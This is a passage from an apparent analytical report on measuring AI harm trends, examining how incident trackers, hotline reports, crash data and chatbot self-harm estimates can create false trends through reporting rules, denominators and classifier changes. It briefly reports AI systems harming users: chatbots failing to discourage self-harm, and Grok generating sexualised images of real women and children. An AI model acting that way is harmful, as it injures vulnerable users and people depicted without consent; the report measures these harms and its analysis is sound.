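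The OECD also reports AIM's entries as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a January conference talk about the monitor, described this share as stable. By October, the OECD said on its website that it had fallen. This suggests that reports of harm haven't grown faster than AI coverage in general, which matters when someone cites AIM's rising total as evidence of a crisis.

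The share of AI news stories that report incidents or hazards can fall while the number reported rises, so a falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer. Suppose the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds 30 incidents and hazards among 1,000 AI stories a day, and a year later finds 45 among 2,000. The share has fallen from 3% to 2.25%, although the number reported has risen by half. The additional stories could be about stock prices, data centres and new products, which have little to do with how many people were exposed to harm.

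### Air crashes in the news

Aviation offers a check on press-based trends because investigators keep good records of crashes whether or not newspapers cover them. Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, searched four national Dutch newspapers from 1991 to 2015 and found 9,443 articles that mentioned an air crash. They divided each year's count by the number of articles the newspapers published that year, about 3.5 million over the whole period, so that longer newspapers wouldn't create a false trend. The share of articles mentioning crashes rose over the period, while commercial crashes and the deaths in them fell.

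Part of the rise is probably due to Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, killing nearly 200 Dutch people. The coverage from 2011 to 2015 was mostly about political conflict. But *Do news media kill?* (2022) found much the same in the United States. It compared news attention with accident records from 1996 to 2017, and found that both air and road accidents became more prominent in the news without reflecting the real trends. Kolomiiets summarises the aviation result as more attention per fatal accident while accidents became rarer, and warns that databases that rely on press reports will over-represent the events that attract attention.

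An AI tracker wouldn't reproduce this distortion exactly, because it merges articles about the same event. But its count still rises when greater interest leads newspapers to cover minor events they would once have ignored, such as a robotaxi blocking a driveway.

A misleading trend can do harm. In the Dutch study, fewer people flew in months with more crash coverage, but the number of crashes made no detectable difference. In the US study, more attention to air accidents was followed by relatively more road traffic and more fatal road accidents over the next few months. Neither result proves that news coverage caused the change, but the explanation is plausible because driving is more dangerous than flying.

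### When police records and victims disagreed

England and Wales have two long-running measures of crime. Police forces count the offences they record, and the Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced. The Office for National Statistics compared the two using similar types of crime and found that both fell between the years ending March 2003 and March 2014. After that, the survey's estimates generally kept falling while police-recorded crime rose, mainly because the police had improved their recording.

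The gap between police-recorded crime and the survey's estimates was especially wide in the year to June 2017. Recorded offences rose from 4.6 million to 5.2 million, according to PoliticsHome's *Police recorded crime rises 13%*. Survey figures published the same day showed a 9% fall in comparable crimes, according to the BBC's *Crime rises by 13% in England and Wales, ONS statistics say*.

If both figures had covered the same offences, then by the growth rule, the share of crimes that the police recorded would have had to rise by about 24% (1.13 / 0.91 ≈ 1.24) to reconcile them. This is a rough estimate. The real change could have been smaller or larger, because the police figures also cover crimes against businesses and other offences outside the survey.

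ONS considers the survey generally the better measure of trends for the crimes and people it covers, because changes in reporting to the police or in police recording don't affect it. But John Flatley, an ONS statistician, judged that some of the increases in the police figures were genuine, particularly in rarer and more harmful crimes. Recorded knife offences had risen by 26%. A household survey finds few victims of such crimes, so it can miss a real increase in them while correctly showing that crime as a whole is falling.

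The same division of labour would suit AI incidents. Repeated surveys could track common harms such as scams, but counts of severe and rare events would still have to come from hospitals, companies and the authorities. No AI survey has yet run with the same questions for long enough to do what the crime survey did in 2017.

### A hotline's 1.5 million AI reports

The fastest-rising official count of AI harm comes from the CyberTipline, where the public and online companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean the problem grew more than 300-fold in two years.

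Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. The reason became public only in January 2026, through a Bloomberg investigation. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with a database of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It had also set the matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, which it said produced a high percentage of false positives.

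The reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company could tick it if a user had created an abuse image with AI or asked for one, or if an old photograph had turned up in training data. Companies ticked the box on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon filed 380,000 of these and OpenAI 75,000, together 94% of the total. *The New York Times* wrote that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

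The other reports from 2025 fall into these groups:

| What the report concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | More than 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | More than 12,000 |
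| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the 2024 total of 67,000. But Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the AI box ticked, the other companies and the public filed only about 36,000 that year, and their reports grew ninefold. Both increases are far below the 22-fold rise in the raw totals, and part of either may come from companies scanning more of what their users do.

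Amazon's reports don't mean that the problem is small. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. NCMEC staff had labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. Hundreds of thousands of reports in the same system thus carried the AI label without containing AI-generated material, while many AI-generated files lacked it.

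The hotline also shows how a new law can raise a count. In 2024 the REPORT Act required online companies to report child sex trafficking. Companies sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC says the reports are beginning to give a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening, and it doesn't present the twelvefold rise as an equal increase in trafficking.

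AI incident counts will have the same break when New York's reporting law and the EU's postponed rules take effect. If a regulator receives ten reports in the year before reporting becomes mandatory and 100 in the year after, the increase is very weak evidence of a change in safety. Comparing the second and third years under the law will be more informative, once companies have learned what they have to report.

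### Trends that come from the estimate

An estimate of the true total, which is meant to remove the effect of reporting, can create a false trend if it uses an outdated reporting rate. If the rate rises by 10% a year and the analyst keeps using the old one, the estimate will be 10% too high after one year and 61% too high after five, so it will show steady growth even if the true total never changed.

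A revised method can also distort the trend in a single step. For the same number of laboratory cases, the latest US multiplier for *Campylobacter* infections would give 74% more illnesses than the 2011 one. Anyone who read the two editions as a time series would mistake this correction for a rise in infections.

AI incident trackers rely on language models to sort their entries, so replacing the model can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 2,000 incidents are severe each year. One model recognises 80% of the severe incidents and wrongly marks 2% of the others, so it labels 118 incidents severe. A newer model recognises 90% but wrongly marks 5%, so it labels 185. A tracker that switched to the newer model in January would report a 57% rise in severe incidents that year.

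AIM made such a switch in November 2024. The OECD is right to reprocess older entries, but until it finishes, any jump around that date is suspect.

Whether a borderline case counts as an incident depends on the classifier. In October 2026, AIM had two entries about weaknesses that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. It labelled one an incident and the other a hazard. It also counted Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident because they disrupted AI services. A slightly different model might have excluded that event and every similar one.

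MIT plans to reclassify all of AIID's incidents with a newer model and revised instructions. Its two human reviewers agreed only modestly on how severe incidents were, scoring 0.31 where 1 would be perfect agreement, so there is no firm standard for judging either model. Reclassifying every year at once at least prevents an artificial jump in the trend when the model changes. Joining the old chart to the new one could reintroduce that jump.

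Smoothing causes the opposite problem, because it can hide a real change. AIM's monthly incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month moving average was 326. If that average covered August to January, the five earlier months averaged about 304, and January was 43% higher. If the count had been steady at 304 before January, the jump to 435 would have raised the six-month average by only 22, or 7%.

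Part of that peak may have come from Musk's chatbot Grok. After an update in late December, users were producing sexualised images of real women and children, by one estimate at a rate of 6,700 an hour. If so, the smoothed line understated a sudden rise in real harm in the month when regulators most needed to see it. Publishing the monthly figures beside the average avoids this, although a single month can also jump because one scandal generated dozens of entries.

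A realistic uncertainty interval may be too wide to show whether harm is rising. Suppose an analyst estimates 10,000 incidents in year 1 and 11,000 in year 2, and each figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 59% to a rise of about 190%.

Comparing two estimates is much more reliable when they share the same error, because an unknown but constant reporting rate cancels out. Overlapping intervals therefore don't always prevent a conclusion about the trend. The analyst must know how much the reporting rate changed, which may be easier to establish than the rate itself.

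Changes in the reporting rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3% in the invented case at the start, an analyst would need to interview about 3,800 victims in each year. If 1% of adults had been victims, finding that many through a general survey would mean contacting around 380,000 people each time.

### Forecasts of counts

A forecast fitted to past counts extends the trend in reporting along with the trend in harm. In the invented case, five more years of 65% growth takes the count from 330 to about 4,040. If harm keeps growing by 10% a year, there will be about 17,700 incidents by then. An analyst who multiplied the forecast count by 50 would estimate about 202,000, more than 11 times the true number.

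That forecast also can't hold indefinitely. Harm grows by only 10% a year, so the reporting rate would have to rise by half every year to produce the rest of the growth. Starting from 3%, it would pass 100% in the ninth year, which is impossible. Growth from better reporting must eventually slow, but a curve fitted to the early years can't be used to predict when.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, to forecast AIM's monthly number of incidents and hazards from data covering January 2018 to October 2024. The number passes 2,500 by 2030 in the worst case, with unchecked adoption of AI, while strong oversight brings a decline after 2025 in the best case.

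AIM could plausibly reach the worst case of 2,500 entries a month by the end of 2030. In November 2026 it was adding about 29 entries a day, or some 860 a month, and that rate would have to grow by about 30% a year. But the forecast's data ended just before AIM changed its classification method, and the OECD has since been revising those entries. Some of the recent growth may also consist of older events and repeats. The monitor could reach 2,500 entries a month without a corresponding rise in harm, or stay well below that number while harm that newspapers don't report grows quickly.

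Forecasting the number of entries is still useful for some purposes. An organization that has to hire editors for a tracker, or an agency that has to read the reports, needs to know how many will arrive, whatever the cause. A forecast of harm would need separate assumptions about use, harm per use and reporting, each with its own uncertainty.

The best-case scenario also makes the trend hard to interpret, because strong oversight usually includes a duty to report. If AI rules affected reporting as the REPORT Act did for trafficking, counts that include companies' reports would rise sharply in the first years even if the rules were preventing harm. A government that had promised a falling count might then conclude that its policy had failed.

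## Measuring harm per use

As in the self-harm estimates above, total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer, if use grows fast enough. Dividing harm by exposure shows how the safety of each use has changed, but it leaves out any harm that AI prevents. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the prevented harm. For example, if robotaxis replace more dangerous human drivers, robotaxi crashes can increase while total crashes fall.

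### Choosing the denominator

The result also depends on the denominator, meaning the kind of use that an analyst divides by. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. A hospital could count every output of its AI software, every decision in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or every patient whose care involved AI. In this invented example, injuries rise from 10 to 15 in a year:

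| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in injuries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,200 | +25% |
| Decisions | 5,000 | 10,000 | −25% |
| Outputs | 200,000 | 600,000 | −50% |

The hospital now uses AI more heavily on each patient. A patient who wants to know the risk of a hospital stay needs the first row, while a doctor who wants to know how far to trust a recommendation needs the second. Outputs are the easiest denominator to inflate, because the hospital can run the software more often in the background, which lowers the rate even if nobody reads the results.

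Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records marked them, but Santoro writes that most records don't. To show that AI had caused patients' injuries, even a hospital with a perfect count would need to compare those patients with similar ones whose doctors worked without AI.

Other fields have even less data. By one estimate, 99% of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. For deepfakes, an analyst could count the files people make, the people who see them, or the situations in which a deepfake could do damage, but no registry covers any of these.

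Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a worsening problem. The injury rate could fall from 2% to 1.5% overall and still double to 4% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients.

### From a question to a classification

Mengesha and colleagues make analysts choose the denominator at the start by defining four things: who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the harm (the opportunity), which event counts as harm (the risk event), and over what period (the timeframe). For self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The analyst then asks in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them in a calendar year. An analyst who cares mainly about teenagers would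 change the subject and might get a different answer.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

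The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Comparing the periods then leads to one of five classifications:

| Harm per use | Amount of use | Classification | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Falling | Rising | Mitigating | Keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Rising | Falling | Concentrating | Protect the people still exposed |
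| Falling | Falling | Receding | Continue the present approach |
| Either trend too uncertain | | Unclassifiable | Collect better data |

These labels describe only the direction of change. A harm can be "mitigating" while its total grows, and a "receding" harm can still injure many people.

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, the measure described earlier of how far the true value could plausibly be from the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values for harm (H) and exposure (E) in each period, and calculates for each draw:

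change in harm per use = (H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁)

A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of no change. Otherwise, it falls into one of the four named classes. Finally, the program lowers the weight of the named classes when the draws differ in direction. For each trend, it subtracts the share of draws that fall from the share that rise. The product of these two differences is the total weight that the four named classes can have.

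This adjustment fails when use is steady. Suppose harm triples while use stays the same. Use will rise slightly in about half the draws and fall in the other half, so the difference is zero and the program returns "unclassifiable" with a weight of 100%. But harm per use has tripled, so the case is escalating under the researchers' written definition. Users of the method therefore need the estimated change in harm per use as well as the label.

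### From 0.15% of users to 4 million failures

No public source counts the conversations that the self-harm question covers, so the researchers combined partial sources. The main one was OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

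The calculation starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers estimated the months between, used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figures up to all chatbots, and counted 18% of the resulting users as American. That gave about 34 million US users a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025. Assuming that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

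They then multiplied by the share of replies that fell short, which they inferred from OpenAI's published tests. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, the calculation breaks down roughly as follows:

| Period | Relevant conversations (millions) | Assumed share that failed | Failures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
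| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

Failures grew by a factor of about 1.7 and conversations by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7.)

With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". The 58.6% reflects a final adjustment that lowers the figure, so it isn't the probability that conversations became safer. Before that adjustment, about 82% of draws on the same inputs show harm per conversation falling as use grows. The 95% interval for harm per conversation in 2025 runs from about 0.2 to 1.7 times its 2024 level, so the inputs don't rule out an increase.

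Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. On these assumptions, failures peaked at about 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December. The December figure was close to that for January 2024, when there were a seventh as many relevant conversations. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within one period.

### Weak steps in the self-harm estimate

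The number of users hardly affects the change in harm per conversation. The researchers calculated failures by multiplying conversations by a failure rate, so doubling the number of users in both years would double both failures and conversations, leaving the ratio unchanged. The simulation nevertheless treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which exaggerates one source of uncertainty. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed failure rates of 60%, 20% and 8%.

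Those rates come from tests that OpenAI deliberately filled with difficult conversations. The company warns that error rates in such tests are "not representative of average production traffic", so the estimate of 4 million failures is probably too high. The trend may be more reliable, because failures fell by similar amounts in tests and in real use after OpenAI updated the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They fell by about 61% in its automated tests, from 23% of replies to 9%, and by an estimated 65% in real use.

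Experts who reviewed replies to 630 difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This is a smaller reduction than the 87% implied by a drop from 60% to 8%. If failures fell by only 52% from August onwards, harm per conversation in 2025 was about 29% lower than in 2024, rather than 45% lower, as in the published estimate.

Using ChatGPT to represent every chatbot is also risky. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption matters more for 2025 than for 2024. Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, a platform popular with teenagers for talking to invented characters, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. If other chatbots handled 40% of the relevant conversations in late 2025 and hadn't improved, harm per conversation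 across all chatbots would have fallen by about 27%.

Combining this assumption with the experts' figure reduces the estimated fall to about 17%. With the same uncertainty factors, the method would then give "unclassifiable" a weight of about 74%. Conversations probably still became safer on average, but these two reasonable changes would reverse the main classification.

The 0.15% figure mostly affects the totals. OpenAI measured it in 2025, and the researchers applied it to all 24 months. It covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a narrower category than seeking support over self-harm. Detection is also difficult because such conversations are rare. If software flags 1,500 out of a million users but wrongly flags one user in 2,000, about 500 of the 1,500 are false alarms. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers it reports.

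A failed reply is also very different from an injury. OpenAI counts a reply as a failure if it doesn't fully comply with its guidelines, and many users who receive one come to no harm. Others may hurt themselves after a conversation where every reply met the guidelines. The trend in failures matches the trend in injuries only if the same share of failures leads to injury each year. If most injuries follow months of intense conversation with a companion chatbot, better replies from ChatGPT may barely change the number of injuries. The estimate is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved in 2025, weaker evidence about chatbots in general, and very weak evidence about self-harm.

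### Crashes per mile and a changed rule

Santoro describes driverless cars as the one AI field where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist, because the event is clear and the miles are measurable. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA declined to add total mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), explaining that the order provides early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

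Mengesha and colleagues therefore took the number of crashes from the government and estimated the miles from industry announcements:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes involving automated driving | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles (millions) | 57 | 187 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crashes nearly doubled but miles more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell to about 58% of their earlier level. With uncertainty factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, the simulation assigned a 91% weight to "mitigating".

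The mileage figures for the two years come from different methods. For 2024, the researchers drew a straight line between totals that a trade association publishes about once a year. For 2025, they divided the mileage Waymo announced by its assumed share of all driverless miles. To get that share, they averaged Waymo's 49% of the industry's miles and its 68% of the industry's crash reports. The crash-report figure is a poor estimate of mileage share, because the two shares are equal only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as its rivals do. Using 49% alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5. Both rates are below the 9.4 for 2024.

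A bigger problem is that the crash count spans a change in NHTSA's reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the old rules required a report when another vehicle hit a driverless car, causing less than $1,000 of damage and no other serious consequences, but the new rules don't. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. Both changes lower the count for 2025 but don't make cars safer.

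The researchers cite the 2023 version of the order and rate the crash data as highly reliable. Their factor of 1.1 allows for a true 2025 count of up to about 1,120. If the new rule removed more than about 100 crashes from the 2025 count, the count comparable with 2024 would exceed that limit.

The rule is less likely to explain the whole fall. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, 740 more than companies reported. If 60% of the year's miles came after the change, the rule would have had to remove about 70% of that period's crashes from the count. That seems high, but most robotaxi crashes are so minor that the annual totals alone can't rule it out. The rate probably fell, though by less than the published 42%.

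A fairer comparison would use January to mid-June of both years, when the old rules applied. NHTSA publishes reports from before and after the change in separate files. Waymo (2025) mentions the new rule in its safety data notes and publishes its driverless miles by location, so analysts could make this comparison for at least the largest operator. They could also compare full years using only crashes that were reportable under both the old and new rules, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

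### Adjusting the news record

Most AI harms have no mandatory reports like those for driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from epidemiology to see how much analysts can learn from news reports instead. The researchers aimed to place each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. No recorded incidents
2. Rare incidents
3. Rapid growth without effective controls
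4. A persistently high rate without effective controls
5. A persistent but lower rate, with controls working
6. Rare incidents, with controls working

The method adjusts the incident counts for reporting delays, use and media attention. The delays average 170 days for the driverless-car incidents in AIID. Statistical programs then search the adjusted series for hidden phases, or for dates when its average shifted.

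For driverless cars, the dates of change in the AIID data matched those in California's mandatory crash reports little better than the phases had. The program found three shifts in the AIID data and five in the crash reports, and only two of the dates matched. Moving the AIID data up to six months earlier or later didn't produce a statistically significant correlation between the two series.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles trended downwards. The researchers conclude that wider deployment, rather than increasing risk, drove the number of incidents. But the downward trend has a p-value of 0.274, which means that if the rate were constant, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong more than a quarter of the time. The data are therefore consistent with either a falling or a constant rate.

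*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* says that expert reading of incident reports reveals changes that the statistics miss. By reading the reports, the researchers identified Waymo's first crash in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023.

That is encouraging, but it isn't a blind test, because the researchers knew the industry's history and had already analysed the official data. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. This presupposes an answer to whether driving became safer, so their reasoning can show when new fleets arrived but can't measure harm per mile.

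Nobody has an official count of deepfake incidents or deepfake use. The researchers used 296 AIID incidents and measured exposure by the number of stars on eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users give a star to a project they like or want to find again. The researchers halved each star's weight every two years, so 10,000 stars counted as 5,000 after two years.

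After the adjustments, the level of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although raw counts didn't surge until 2023. The jump persisted when the researchers varied their settings. But stars measure programmers' interest, so they don't capture scammers' use of commercial face-swapping apps. If use of such apps grew faster than stars did, the apparent rise in risk could simply reflect more use.

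The final label also required judgement. The six-phase rules put the period after March 2022 in phase 5, which means controls are working. The researchers chose phase 4 instead because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. A government would respond very differently to those two labels, and the incident data aren't enough to determine which is right.

### Where the evidence ran out

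Mengesha and colleagues were stricter about the denominator for deliberate attacks. They asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes an annual collection of security incidents, recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Breaches at financial organisations of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300.

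The fall among large organisations may not be real. Verizon didn't know the victim's size in most cases, and the organisations that supply its data change every year. Its records also don't show which breaches involved AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use AI somewhere, but that makes the question hard to separate from one about cyberattacks in general.

Exposure was even harder to measure, because attackers don't announce their attempts and companies rarely report the ones that fail. About 87% of the incidents recorded at large financial organisations in the first year were successful breaches, and 96% in the second. These organisations presumably stop far more attacks than those figures suggest, so the records can't show how often an attack succeeds. Because neither trend was clear, the researchers drew no conclusion.

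For deepfake investment scams, researchers could at least find a plausible direction. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. But only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, while some 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number of AI-related complaints in 2025 could therefore be anywhere between those two figures, a 14-fold range, before allowing for victims who never complain.

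The choice of denominator could also reverse the result. About 249 million US adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed since 2023, so investment-fraud complaints per adult online rose by about half. The number of attempted scams may have grown much faster. If so, each attempt became less likely to succeed even as the average person's risk increased. The researchers suspect this happened, but security companies' figures on deepfakes cover different populations and periods, so they again declined to draw a conclusion.

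They reached the same result for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The best available measure of exposure was the share of US cities whose police use the technology, which was 20% of a sample in 2020. They had to extrapolate the later shares, estimating 25% for 2023 and 27% for 2024. But police searches with one commercial system reportedly doubled within about a year. Counting cities would miss most of that growth, which came from police searching more often rather than from more cities adopting the technology.

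### Comparing incidents with all AI use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent of deaths per mile for generative AI as a whole. No single source covers either incidents or use, so they combined several sources into two indexes, one for incidents and one for use, each starting at 1 in 2023.

The incident index has four parts: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series include banned accounts, content removals and reports of suspected child abuse material. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that AI models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Business spending counts double to balance the four measures that lean towards consumers.

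By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. When the researchers removed any one series, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. They also removed every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions overall. The exception excluded both AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company data with large gaps in 2023.

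The published figures don't entirely fit the description of the indexes as simple averages. Removing ChatGPT's user numbers raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, but removing one series from a simple average could raise it only to about 24. The series without 2023 data must have entered the calculation in some other way. The discrepancy makes the exact percentage harder to trust, but it doesn't reverse the trend.

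The sensitivity tests also can't detect a problem that affects every series. Trout and colleagues suspect that the share of incidents that reach AIID is shrinking as AI failures become less newsworthy. If this were also true of the whole incident index and the share had halved since 2023, harm per use would have fallen to about 39% of its earlier level instead of 19.6%. The share would have had to fall by about 80% to explain the whole decline.

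Other biases also affect the ratio. Companies that look harder for misuse ban more accounts, which raises the incident index and makes the fall look smaller. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which raises the usage index and makes the fall look larger. Google's figures also include AI built into ordinary searches. The researchers admit that their incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented and allegations in lawsuits, and that three yearly figures can't establish a statistically significant trend.

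The pairings of individual series show how much the answer depends on the data:

| Incidents | Use | Incidents per unit of use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents | Business spending on models | 8.7% of the 2023 level |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 12.1% of the 2023 level |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | Messages to ChatGPT | 87.5% of the 2024 level |

Only the last pairing takes both figures from the same company. It shows by far the smallest fall, although it covers only one year and OpenAI's improved detection may have hidden a larger fall. The first two pairings compare mostly public incidents with spending by businesses, which rarely publicise their own failures. Use almost certainly grew much faster than recorded incidents, but the 80% figure is a poor estimate of how much safer each use became.

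The index also doesn't measure how serious each incident is. According to the same report, the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss per incident grew tenfold, an insurer would pay out twice as much per use.

### Figures that companies choose to publish

Nearly all these denominators come from companies or their trade associations, which usually decide what to publish and when. OpenAI released its 0.15% figure in the same announcement as the improvements to its model. A company whose replies had got worse would have little reason to announce it. If ten developers measured their failure rates and only the five that had improved published them, an analyst who applied the published average to all ten would find progress even if the other five had worsened by as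 much.

Companies also control the definitions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods and its users' behaviour change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If it reported 0.10% next year, outsiders couldn't tell whether fewer users were in distress or the company had narrowed its definition. OpenAI could help by applying both the old and new definitions to the same conversations whenever it makes a change.

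The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because they share people and data and so don't confirm one another independently. McGregor, AIID's founder, co-wrote all three main papers, and Santoro advised the project on incident phases. The insurance report's many co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers. These connections don't make the work wrong.

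Outside reviewers could check a company's failure rate with a fairly small sample. If they graded 1,000 randomly chosen self-harm conversations and found that the chatbot failed in 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If it failed in 8% of another 1,000 a year later, the margin would be about 1.7 points, and chance could not plausibly explain the drop. Agreeing on what counts as a failure would be harder. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The reviewers would also need some conversations that the company's software hadn't flagged, because if the software missed the worst cases, the chatbot would look safer than it is.

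## Which number suits which policy decision

The value of estimating unreported incidents depends on how the estimate will be used. An engineer fixing a chatbot can work from one well-documented case, but a minister dividing a budget could be badly misled by even a thousand, because those cases leave out unreported incidents.

### Learning from a failure

A single verified case, such as the bus that hit a wall in Toyooka, is often enough for an engineer if the record explains how the failure happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a scheme from aviation that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision that failed to stop it, and the organisation's processes. In Anthropic's three test intrusions, the unsafe act was connecting a test environment to the internet by mistake. An investigator would then ask why the mistake was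 easy to make, who should have noticed it, and whether the company required anyone to check. The answers don't depend on how many other companies have made the same mistake.

An estimate of how often a fault occurs helps set priorities. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses can perhaps wait for the next release, but one that occurs once in a thousand may justify withdrawing the product.

When engineers use incident reports to prevent repeat failures, recording the wrong cause does more harm than missing some cases. If a team blames the model for a fault in a database the model was reading, the team will retrain the model and the failure will come back. Even a small collection of incidents can keep a product team from having to start "from zero", in the words of a note from the AI Incident Database, though engineers can't learn from a type of failure that nobody reports.

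### Acting once harm passes a threshold

Suppose a regulator must open an inquiry if a product injures more than 100 people in a year. A verified count above 100 is enough to require the inquiry, but a lower count doesn't rule it out, because unreported injuries could bring the total above 100.

| Verified injuries | Plausible reporting rate | True total | Open an inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Not needed | At least 130 | Yes |
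| 40 | Unknown | At least 40 | Unsettled |
| 40 | 3–15% | 267–1,333 | Yes |
| 10 | 3–15% | 67–333 | Unsettled |

An estimate would not help with the decision in the first row. The regulator only has to check the entries for false reports and duplicates, because the count would no longer exceed 100 if 30 or more were removed.

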